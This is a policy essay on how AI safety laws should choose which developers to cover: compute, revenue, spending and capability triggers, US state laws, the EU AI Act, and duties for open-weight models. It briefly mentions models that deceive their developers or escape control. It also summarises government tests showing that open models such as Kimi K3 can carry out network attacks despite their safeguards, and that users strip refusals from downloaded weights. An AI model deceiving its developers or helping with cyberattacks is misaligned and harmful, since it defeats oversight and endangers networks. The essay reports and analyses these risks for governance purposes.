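| CAISI | Overall capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | The best available on each day | 4 months on average |
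| Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI may slightly underestimate the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Its simulated networks also had no defenders. Epoch AI suspects that the gap between open-weight and closed models is larger than estimated, partly because closed developers do not always release their best models. AISI's result covers only cyber capabilities, while Amodei's greatest worry about misuse seems to be biology, where he expects attackers to have a large advantage over defenders. Still, none of the estimated gaps is close to two years.

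Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an example of such a lag. Moonshot launched the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They achieved the most serious kind of attack, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

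On The Last Ones, a multi-step cyberattack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it access and tells it to. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The assessment was preliminary and used few tests, but it suggests that a model can be far behind the frontier and still be dangerous.

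Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, supports the same conclusion. Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Real attackers use open models too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

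So the premise holds for open-weight developers, at least in cyber, but it is less certain for small developers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and these tests give no evidence that a firm of ten people could train a similar model from scratch.

### Why capability and spending come apart

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, may spare a small firm much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer went through. Amodei argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the US frontier, though not level with it.

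Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder points out that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 does worse on cyber tasks than on general ones. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain few examples to learn from. This is a hypothesis, and Moonshot may instead have trained the model less on hacking. If the distillation hypothesis is right, a closed model's filters also keep some dangerous skills out of the models distilled from it.

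There is some evidence that distillation doesn't fully explain Z.AI's results. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a post on a personal site, describes a private security test in which GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6, the model from which Z.AI had allegedly distilled it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that Z.AI is very good at its work and has been building such models since 2021.

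Better methods also reduce the compute a developer needs. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company could not afford simply to scale up and had to focus on research and efficiency, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the new model's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2. If this means that the same capability takes 2.5 times less compute, a model that would have needed 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods would need only 4 × 10²⁴, which is below Anthropic's compute threshold.

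Something like this has already happened. The table below uses Epoch AI's estimates, of which the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on the general index | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No |

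Kimi K2.5 nearly matches GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover GPT-4, which is much weaker than either, but not Kimi K2.5.

A firm can also download a strong model and pay only for the last stage of training. This is probably the best reason to think that small developers can reach dangerous capability. Fortune reports that the coding company Cursor used the Kimi model to help build its Composer 2 model. If a startup spent very little to make a downloaded model better at hacking, a rule based on capability could cover it, but a rule based on revenue or total spending would miss it.

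### A fixed limit or a moving one

"The same capability" can refer to a fixed limit or a relative one. A fixed limit is a specific ability, such as completing The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts. A relative limit depends on how a model compares with the best one available. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a relative definition, with no compute threshold and a boundary for "frontier AI" that moves as the technology improves.

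Whether Kimi K3 is covered depends on the choice between a fixed and a relative limit. It meets the fixed limit just described because it completed the attack once. But it would fall below a relative limit set at half the leading models' score on ExploitBench, since its score of 32 is 42% of their 76.

If the best open-weight model trails the best closed model by four to seven months, open-weight developers would cross a fixed capability limit that much later than closed developers. A government would have about that long to learn from tests on closed models, and defenders would have the same time to repair their systems, before anyone could download a model with the same ability.

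The number of developers above a fixed capability limit keeps growing. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. A fixed limit could therefore come to cover university groups and hobbyists. By then the capability may be so common that one more model with it adds little risk, and defences may have improved. The regulator would have to review the limit regularly and raise it when it no longer marks a serious danger.

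A relative limit would cover every model less than k months behind the frontier. The best open-weight model would be covered only if its lag, L, is smaller than k, however dangerous the model is. If k is three months and L stays above four, open-weight models never face the duties, even after they can do everything that worries governments today. If k is a year, they always face the duties, even if frontier models turn out to be harmless. If k is six months, whether GLM-5.2 is covered depends on whether the regulator measures the lag with AISI's short tasks or its simulated networks.

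A relative limit also makes one company's duties depend on how capable another company's models are. In April 2026, AISI recorded unusually large jumps in cyber capability from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Under a relative limit, such a jump could free slower developers from their duties even though their own models had not changed.

The argument about victims therefore supports a fixed limit. A relative limit is better for deciding where to send scarce testers first, because nobody has yet examined the newest abilities.

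### Problems with a capability trigger

Unlike training compute, a model's capability is unknown until someone tests it. Z.ai said GLM-5.3's hacking ability was "emergent" and appeared as the company gave the model longer and more varied practice at software development, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Axios, however, describes Chinese labs as tuning their models for cyber tasks. A law that requires tests only for dangerous models is circular if only tests can identify which models are dangerous.

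The usual solution has two stages. A regulator uses a cheap measure to decide who must take a basic test, then uses the result to decide who owes the full set of duties. The first measure can be compute, as Amodei proposes in his essay, but the example of Kimi K2.5 shows that it should not be the only one. A regulator could also require the basic test from any developer whose model scores well on public benchmarks or was built on top of a strong existing model. More small firms would then have to take the basic test, so it would have to be quick and cheap.

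Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 suggests that testing before publication is practical. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that security checks delayed the weights by only two weeks. Z.AI could hold the weights back because it tested the model before publishing them.

If a bad test result brings expensive duties and no result brings none, a less careful company might prefer not to test. Anthropic's framework would therefore make testing itself a duty. Developers would face penalties for skipping required evaluations or making false statements about them, and independent evaluators would assess the risks themselves. Because companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. These measures are sensible, but in the June framework they bind only developers above the compute and money thresholds,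 so a firm below the thresholds could legally skip the tests. Even a developer that does test can test badly, for example by giving the model too few attempts or poor tools.

A harder objection is that the same test burdens some developers more than others. Testing takes a larger share of a small firm's budget, though a government could cover the cost. Funding would not solve the problem for open-weight developers. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters and try again. An open-weight developer can only remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private, because users can strip filters and refusals from a downloaded model.

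The wording of the test can widen or narrow this difference. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. If a law tested models this way and set a limit on raw ability, the leading closed models would fail well before Kimi K3. The Anthropic framework's test instead applies to models "as deployed", with their active safeguards counted. Under that wording, a closed model could pass because of its filters while an equally capable open-weight model fails.

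Supporters of equal duties can reply that this is fair because the open-weight model puts more people at risk. They can add that the burden is not permanent. Amodei points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which may make open-weight models safer. Until such methods work, though, applying the same test to everyone would in practice ban publishing the most dangerous weights, and supporters should be prepared to defend that ban.

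## The case for duties that rise with a developer's size

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier models, and all three put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. Even if small developers can also cause harm, supporters can argue that a large developer takes many risks besides releasing models, and that regulators have too few experts to watch everyone.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make this case in detail in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They use "entity-based regulation" to mean rules that apply because of some property of the developer, such as how much it spends, rather than a property of its models or how people use them. Ball later joined the White House's science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

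### Why regulate the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan start with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Critics objected that computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would gradually take in ordinary models. Lawmakers then added a second condition, that the training compute cost at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

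In the same month, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. The smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's limit. Part of its ability came from the compute it used while answering, which a threshold based on training compute does not count.

Training compute is also becoming harder to count. Developers once used about 99% of it in the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025 the later stages took perhaps 10 to 20%, and they relied heavily on data that other models had generated. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the compute behind those data should count, and whether a run that fails and restarts should count twice. Another question is whether the law should cover a new model trained below the limit if a covered model designed its improved architecture.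 Lawmakers could answer these questions, but two states might answer them differently, and a model would then fall under one state's law and not the other's.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are also wary of using dangerous capabilities as the trigger. Researchers disagree about which capabilities matter and how to measure them, and a model may develop them partway through training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that such a trigger would discourage testing, but that is less of a problem in the two-stage approach, where another trigger, such as spending, determines who must test.

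They also argue that many risks come from a firm's conduct. Suppose a developer discovers a much better training method and guards it so badly that a foreign government steals it. Tests on the developer's models would not detect this, nor would they detect that it had hired a saboteur or quietly abolished the committee that reviews risky decisions. Models can also be dangerous in combination. If a very capable agent knows nothing about biological weapons but a much weaker model has that knowledge, testing either alone would miss what they could do together.

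Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because a widely used AI system needs constant monitoring for new attacks. A manufacturer's later actions don't usually make a drug riskier once it has left the factory, so regulators approve the product. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank.

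That seems right for closed models. But published weights are much like a drug that has left the factory, because the developer can no longer change the copies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own analogy therefore implies that open-weight models need at least some rules about the product.

Their illustrative trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms are building frontier systems, so a high threshold would spare nearly all startups and let regulators concentrate on a few companies. Legislators without technical training could also tell when the figure needed changing. The duties could then cover the whole firm. For example, a developer might report every few months on any dangerous new abilities it had found, and nobody would have to decide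 whether an update counts as a "new model".

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that firms could not easily use subsidiaries to stay under the limit, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and so few firms are near the limit that the attempt would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that their trigger would cover too few developers.

### What a size threshold should measure

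Bommasani and colleagues call regulation proportionate when a firm's duties match the risk it creates and the firm has the resources to carry them out. But a developer with few resources can create a large risk, and this case causes most of the difficulty with size thresholds.

Their report distinguishes four kinds of threshold, based on the developer (headcount or revenue), the resources spent on the model (training compute or money), the model itself (test results), or its impact (number of users). The right one depends on the goal. Headcount or revenue makes sense if lawmakers want to protect young companies, but test results are closer to what they care about if they want to prevent misuse.

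The measures also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Outsiders may find training compute hard to verify, but they can repeat a capability test. Revenue is probably the easiest to check, because accountants already measure it, but it is the least informative about the model. Checking matters because an earlier AI rule in New York let firms decide whether it covered them, and many concluded that it did not.

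Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential and possibly risky model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all looked small by headcount in 2025. A headcount rule could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids that second problem because it counts only spending on AI, but it would still miss a dangerous model that was cheap to build. Bommasani and colleagues also advise against relying on training compute alone, and recommend it at most as a first filter.

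### The state laws

California enacted SB 53 three months after that report. The law uses compute as a first filter and then adds revenue, one of the general measures the report had warned about. The legislature's stated aim was to learn about risks from the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

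New York moved in the same direction. The legislature's original RAISE Act based its trigger on the cost of training compute. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. One of these changes replaced the compute-cost trigger with one of $500 million in revenue, according to Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

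Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of leading models will operate in these states anyway.

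All three laws define a frontier developer as one that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had combined revenue with its affiliates above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table compares SB 53 with the amended New York text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

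| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers | All | Yes | Not in this law | Yes |
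| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large only | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large only | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | Usually every three months |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to report internally | Large only | Yes | Not in this law | Yes |
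| File ownership details and pay towards the regulator's costs | Large only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large only | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | Large only | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The duties that apply to everyone are light. The "basic facts" include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but no test results. None of the three laws requires a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue to test its model for dangerous abilities. Incident reports cover only extreme events, such as a loss of control that injures someone or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

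The main civil penalties also apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot use these provisions to fine it. California does let a safety employee sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation and recover legal fees.

The Illinois audit is the largest addition. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and examines whether the developer has given senior staff real power to carry out its framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a copy with any sensitive passages removed.

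The audit checks whether a developer complies with the law and its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass every year.

### Europe and a federal proposal

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' limit. The Act has no revenue test. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the regulator can also consider other evidence, such as benchmark results or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A panel of scientists can alert the regulator to a model that poses systemic risk but doesn't meet the numerical criteria. The Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to models with systemic risk.

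The Act makes concessions for small firms, and in 2026 the EU extended them to a new class of "small mid-caps". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these firms exceed the limits for small and medium-sized enterprises but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. Because a firm has to meet only one of the financial limits, a startup with 300 staff, no sales and €2 billion in the bank would qualify.

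These concessions would not help a startup much with a frontier model. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists them as simpler technical documentation, lighter quality management and lower penalties, under Articles 11, 17, 63 and 99. None of those articles is in the chapter on general-purpose models, and DLA Piper (2026) confirms that the rules for such models remain in place. Under Article 56, reporting commitments in the EU's codes of practice should reflect a firm's size and capacity, so a startup with a very large model may have less to report, but it still has to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks.

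In the United States, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would apply federal rules to a developer if

training compute ≥ 10²⁶ FLOP, and

spending on training AI models in the past year ≥ $100 million.

The blueprint covers few developers but would regulate them more tightly than the states do. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, and government examiners would check that each developer's framework is adequate and that the developer follows it. Officials could halt a dangerous model for 72 hours and could ask a court for an extension. One team of examiners would work like the Federal Reserve staff who continuously supervise the largest US banks.

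ARI accepts that compute is an imperfect measure. Its regulator would review the limit on a fixed schedule and eventually adopt a definition based on capability. Until then, $100 million in spending is a much lower threshold than $500 million in revenue, particularly for a company that has no sales yet.

### Five invented developers

The five invented developers below illustrate the differences with numbers. Each offers its model in the EU and in all three states.

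| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Part spent on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 5 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Well-funded startup | 2 × 10²⁶ | None | $1.2 billion | $400 million |
| Open-weight lab that uses distillation | 3 × 10²⁵ | $200 million | $300 million | $80 million |
| State lab | 2 × 10²⁶ | None | $300 million | $50 million |
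| Small fine-tuner | 6 × 10²⁴, nearly all by the original developer | $2 million | $1 million | $200,000 |

The state lab's training bill is low because a government computing centre lends it the chips for free. The fine-tuner downloads another company's open-weight model and makes it better at hacking.

| Trigger | Incumbent | Startup | Open-weight lab | State lab | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
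| EU: over 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Escapes |
| State laws, basic duties: over 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Escapes | Covered on compute alone | Escapes |
| State laws, full duties: also over $500 million revenue | Covered | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| ARI: 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million on training | Covered | Covered | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example: over $1 billion on AI research | Covered | Covered | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
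| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal: over 10²⁵ FLOP, and over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending | Covered | Covered | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |

The startup's duties depend on whether a rule measures revenue or spending. It has trained a very large model and can spend over a billion dollars a year, but the state laws don't require it to have a safety framework or an auditor. If it launched a successful product in January 2028, its full duties would start in 2029, because the laws use the previous year's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would apply sooner because it includes planned spending. However, if the startup spent $900 million instead of $1.2 billion, ARI's threshold would cover it, but theirs and Anthropic's would not.

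The open-weight lab escapes every US trigger, although distillation may have brought its model within months of the frontier. Counting the compute behind its training data would make almost no difference. Running a model takes roughly 2 operations per active parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training. If the lab used a stronger model with 100 billion active parameters to write a trillion tokens of training data, that would add

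2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is less than 1% of the lab's total. To bring it above 10²⁶, a law would have to count the training of the stronger model too, which another company did and paid for. The EU's lower limit does cover the lab. But a lab as efficient as the one behind Kimi K2.5 would escape that limit as well, unless the regulator designated its model on other grounds.

The state lab escapes the spending triggers because the computing centre's costs are not counted as the lab's. A regulator could combine them, as it would for two companies under common control, but it would need to see a government's internal accounts. It is also unclear whether the basic duties in state law cover the lab, because New York and Illinois define a developer as a nongovernmental body.

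None of these rules cover the fine-tuner, and that might not change if it started from a stronger model. Suppose the original developer had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the state laws, the original training run counts toward whether a model is a frontier model. But the California and New York laws also refer to the computing power that "the person has used", so they probably cover the original developer but not the fine-tuner. The Illinois law omits that phrase, so it is less clear whether it would cover the fine-tuner.

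A rich company can also escape the state laws by never training a model above 10²⁶ operations, even if it spends $5 billion a year on dozens of smaller models that work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger has the advantage of covering this company, because it leaves compute out.

### Ability to pay and danger

The obvious objection to these rules is that revenue measures what a developer can afford, not how much harm its model could do. Revenue is an imperfect guide even to harms that grow with the number of users, because a free model can have millions of users and earn nothing. It is a worse guide to severe misuse.

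Supporters can reply that regulators have to set priorities. ARI, which wants the government to examine every covered developer, doubts that officials could keep up if the number of developers, models and risks grew. It also thinks there isn't yet a healthy market for independent examiners, which is a problem for Illinois, where large developers will need qualified auditors from 2028. If there are too few experts to examine a handful of companies, it would be a poor use of their time to have some of these experts inspect hundreds of fine-tuners.

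This is a good reason to limit audits and inspections to large developers, but a much weaker reason to limit duties that require little work. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a duty to report incidents burdens a developer only when an incident happens. Protecting whistleblowers takes little of a regulator's time. The state laws already apply most of these duties to developers with less than $500 million in revenue, but only to those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so neither duty covers the open-weight lab or the fine-tuner. For models below that limit, California and Illinois only encourage incident reports.

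The reply about internal risks is stronger, at least as a case for a spending trigger. A developer that uses AI to automate its own research needs enough computing power to run many copies of a model, which is expensive. ARI adds that models can reach dangerous capability levels inside a company before the public has access to them. Stolen training methods and sabotage also matter more at a leading laboratory. Research spending tracks these risks reasonably well, but revenue does not. The startup with no sales could run as many copies of its model as a company with the same computing budget and a popular product. Lawmakers who accept this argument should therefore prefer a spending trigger to the revenue trigger that all three states chose. They should also count computing power that somebody else pays for, so that the trigger covers the state lab.

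Neither reply deals with what people do with a model after its release, as Ball and Ramakrishnan admit. If dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, they think entity-based rules would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they say they have no very good answer for the rest. Strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models.

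In July 2025, they treated such a spread as a future possibility. A year later, the AISI tests showed that the best open-weight models were close behind closed ones at cyberattacks. These results make it harder to argue that a law covering only the largest firms is enough, though they don't weaken the case for supervising those firms closely.

Under a better rule, a model's danger would decide whether its developer has to test it and fix any problems found, while the developer's size would decide how often inspectors visit and how much of the cost the developer pays. The state laws instead impose serious duties only on developers with both high compute and high revenue, so a developer with a dangerous model but little revenue has almost no duties.

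California's legislature foresaw part of this problem, acknowledging in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. But its instructions are to keep "frontier developer" focused on companies at the frontier and "large frontier developer" on well-resourced ones. The open-weight lab and the fine-tuner will therefore probably stay outside both definitions, even if the department updates them perfectly.

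## Whether open-weight developers should face lighter or stricter duties

A developer that publishes its weights can no longer filter requests, ban users or switch the model off. Some people conclude that open-weight developers should have fewer safety duties than closed ones, because they cannot perform many of the usual ones. Others conclude that they should have more, because they cannot undo a mistake. These views are partly compatible, since the first is mostly about duties after release and the second about duties before it.

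### The case for lighter duties

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter dated July 24, sets out the industry's case. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first 25 signatories. OpenAI and Google have since signed, along with more than 200 other organizations, but Anthropic has not.

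The signatories argue that many people can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it, while a closed model can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. There is some evidence that open models let researchers examine more. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that among the studies it reviewed, most of those that fine-tuned models or examined their internals needed the weights. Researchers who worked with closed models did almost nothing except send them prompts and read the answers.

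The letter also argues that customers who run and adapt a model themselves do not depend on one supplier, and that companies have to compete on price when several can offer the same model. Many of the signatories would profit from this, since Nvidia sells the chips and the cloud companies rent out the computers, but their customers would benefit too.

On security, the signatories admit that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions of a published model, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 supports the second argument. Security teams that relied on the model lost it overnight because of a government order, whereas a team with downloaded weights could have kept working.

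These are good reasons not to ban open weights, which is what the letter mainly opposes. They are weaker reasons to exempt open-weight developers from testing, because a test before release delays the benefits without removing them, as with Z.AI's two-week delay to GLM-5.3. The letter also calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is hard to reconcile with its admission about modified versions, because thousands of people may have the weights before anyone demonstrates the harm.

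The comparison with open-source software, on which the letter relies heavily, has a similar gap. When volunteers find a flaw in an open-source web server, the people running it install the fix because the flaw endangers them. But if volunteers find that a model gives useful help with cyberattacks, it matters most that attackers switch to a safer version, and they have good reason to keep the old one.

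Supporters of lighter duties also argue that a developer cannot be responsible for what other people do to its model. This objection came up repeatedly in the debate over SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. A developer might publish a harmless model, and a stranger might retrain it on stolen hacking tools. If the law held the original developer responsible for every such version, even a careful developer could face unlimited liability, and the sensible response would be to publish nothing.

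That seems right as an objection to unlimited liability, but it doesn't rule out responsibility for changes a developer can easily foresee. Developers know that users will train away a model's refusals, often within days, so they can reasonably test what the model does without them. The final version of SB 1047 drew a similar line. Anyone who used a large amount of computing power to fine-tune a covered model, and spent more than $10 million doing so, became a developer with their own duties, while smaller modifications remained partly the original developer's responsibility. The bill's shutdown requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control.

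A proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, promotes open weights but requires checks before release. Leading US laboratories want a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would grant this protection only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, and each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbour would cover cooperation between competitors, so it would not excuse a laboratory from safety duties.

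However, the proposal might give laboratories that do not want to publish their models a reason to welcome a failed evaluation. The institute reports that leading laboratories avoid publishing even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. If its model failed, such a laboratory would keep the antitrust protection and blame the evaluator for the unpublished weights, unless the agreement also required it to fix the problem and try again.

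### How much a release adds

The best argument for lighter duties is probably the one from marginal risk, which the letter does not make. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk. That risk can be negative if, for example, a release helps defenders more than attackers.

On this view, a rule that treats every open-weight model as a new danger makes little sense. Most are weaker than models people can already download, and even the best trail closed models by some months.

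How much an open-weight release adds to misuse risk depends heavily on what it is compared with. Estimates of the gap between open and closed models usually come from tests of closed models with their filters off, but a criminal cannot easily switch those filters off. An open model that matches a closed model from six months ago may therefore still give a criminal something new. For misuse, the fairer comparison is with the best model people can already download, and by that standard any open model that surpasses it adds something.

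Marginal risk can also creep upward. Suppose a regulator accepts any release that raises the risk of a serious cyberattack by no more than 5% above its current level. Each developer compares its model with the last one published, and each passes. After 15 such releases the risk is

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1

times what it was at the start, although nobody has broken the rule. The regulator could avoid this by measuring from a fixed date, but then the latest developer would have to answer for risk that its predecessors added. No version of the rule is fair in every respect. A regulator that uses marginal risk should at least keep track of the total.

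### Publication as the last point of control

The case for stricter duties starts with the fact that an open-weight developer cannot recall or repair copies of its model after publication. It therefore has to finish all the checks before publication, while a closed developer could spread them over the life of its product.

Licence terms do little to restore control. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. A company can sue for breach of licence, but it may never find out who has downloaded its model, and it is unlikely to be able to bring a foreign army to court.

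Özcan and colleagues also describe how uneven voluntary checks were in 2025. Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and added protections. DeepSeek's open-weight model R1, which the company had published with few constraints, scored higher than Opus 4 on an index of general ability. This does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because general ability is not the same as knowledge of weapons. It does show that one company's caution achieves little if a competitor can publish a similar model without checking it for similar risks.

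In a more recent RAND paper, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They set out four criteria for evaluations in proportion to those risks and checked the 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

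These are RAND's own criteria, and a model that fails them may be harmless, especially if it is small. But the result is evidence against the view that open-weight developers will test properly without a duty to do so. It also suggests that applying the usual closed-model tests to open models would not be enough.

Developers can test open-weight models before releasing them. In 2025 OpenAI promised to assess its planned open-weight model under the safety framework it used for its closed models, and then delayed the release, citing safety concerns. But nobody outside the company had a say in the decision, and another developer could have skipped the process.

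### Tiers and stages

A developer can also choose an option between publishing the weights and keeping them secret. Özcan and colleagues propose a scheme with roughly four levels, in which access should depend on how well the developer has demonstrated safety.

| Level | Who gets what | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone gets the weights | Most models, if a credible assessment finds the risk low |
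| Verified access | Credentialed researchers get the weights | Models above a safety threshold that have clear scientific benefits |
| Sandbox | Users work with the model in a controlled environment, without the weights | Lower-risk experiments with a model that is too risky to hand over |
| No release | Nobody outside gets the model | Models that the developer cannot release safely |

Government safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as biosecurity to help set the thresholds. For verified access, the paper points to medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which share sensitive data only with approved researchers who meet security standards.

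The comparison with medical data is useful but probably too optimistic. A leak from a medical database is serious, but it does not let strangers carry out cyberattacks. If each approved researcher independently has a 0.1% chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak among N researchers is

1 − 0.999ᴺ,

which is about 10% for 100 researchers and 63% for 1,000. One leak is enough to turn verified access into open download. The second level therefore suits small groups with good security. The sandbox avoids the problem because the weights stay with the developer, but it gives up some of the research access that CSET found so important.

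According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines Lab's release scheme starts with monitored access through the company's servers and ends with a full release of the weights, and the company widens access only when the evidence supports it. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 worked in a similar way. Staging lets a developer learn from real users while it can still decide not to release the weights. But a model that behaves well on monitored servers can still become dangerous after someone fine-tunes it, so the early stages have to include people who deliberately try to modify it.

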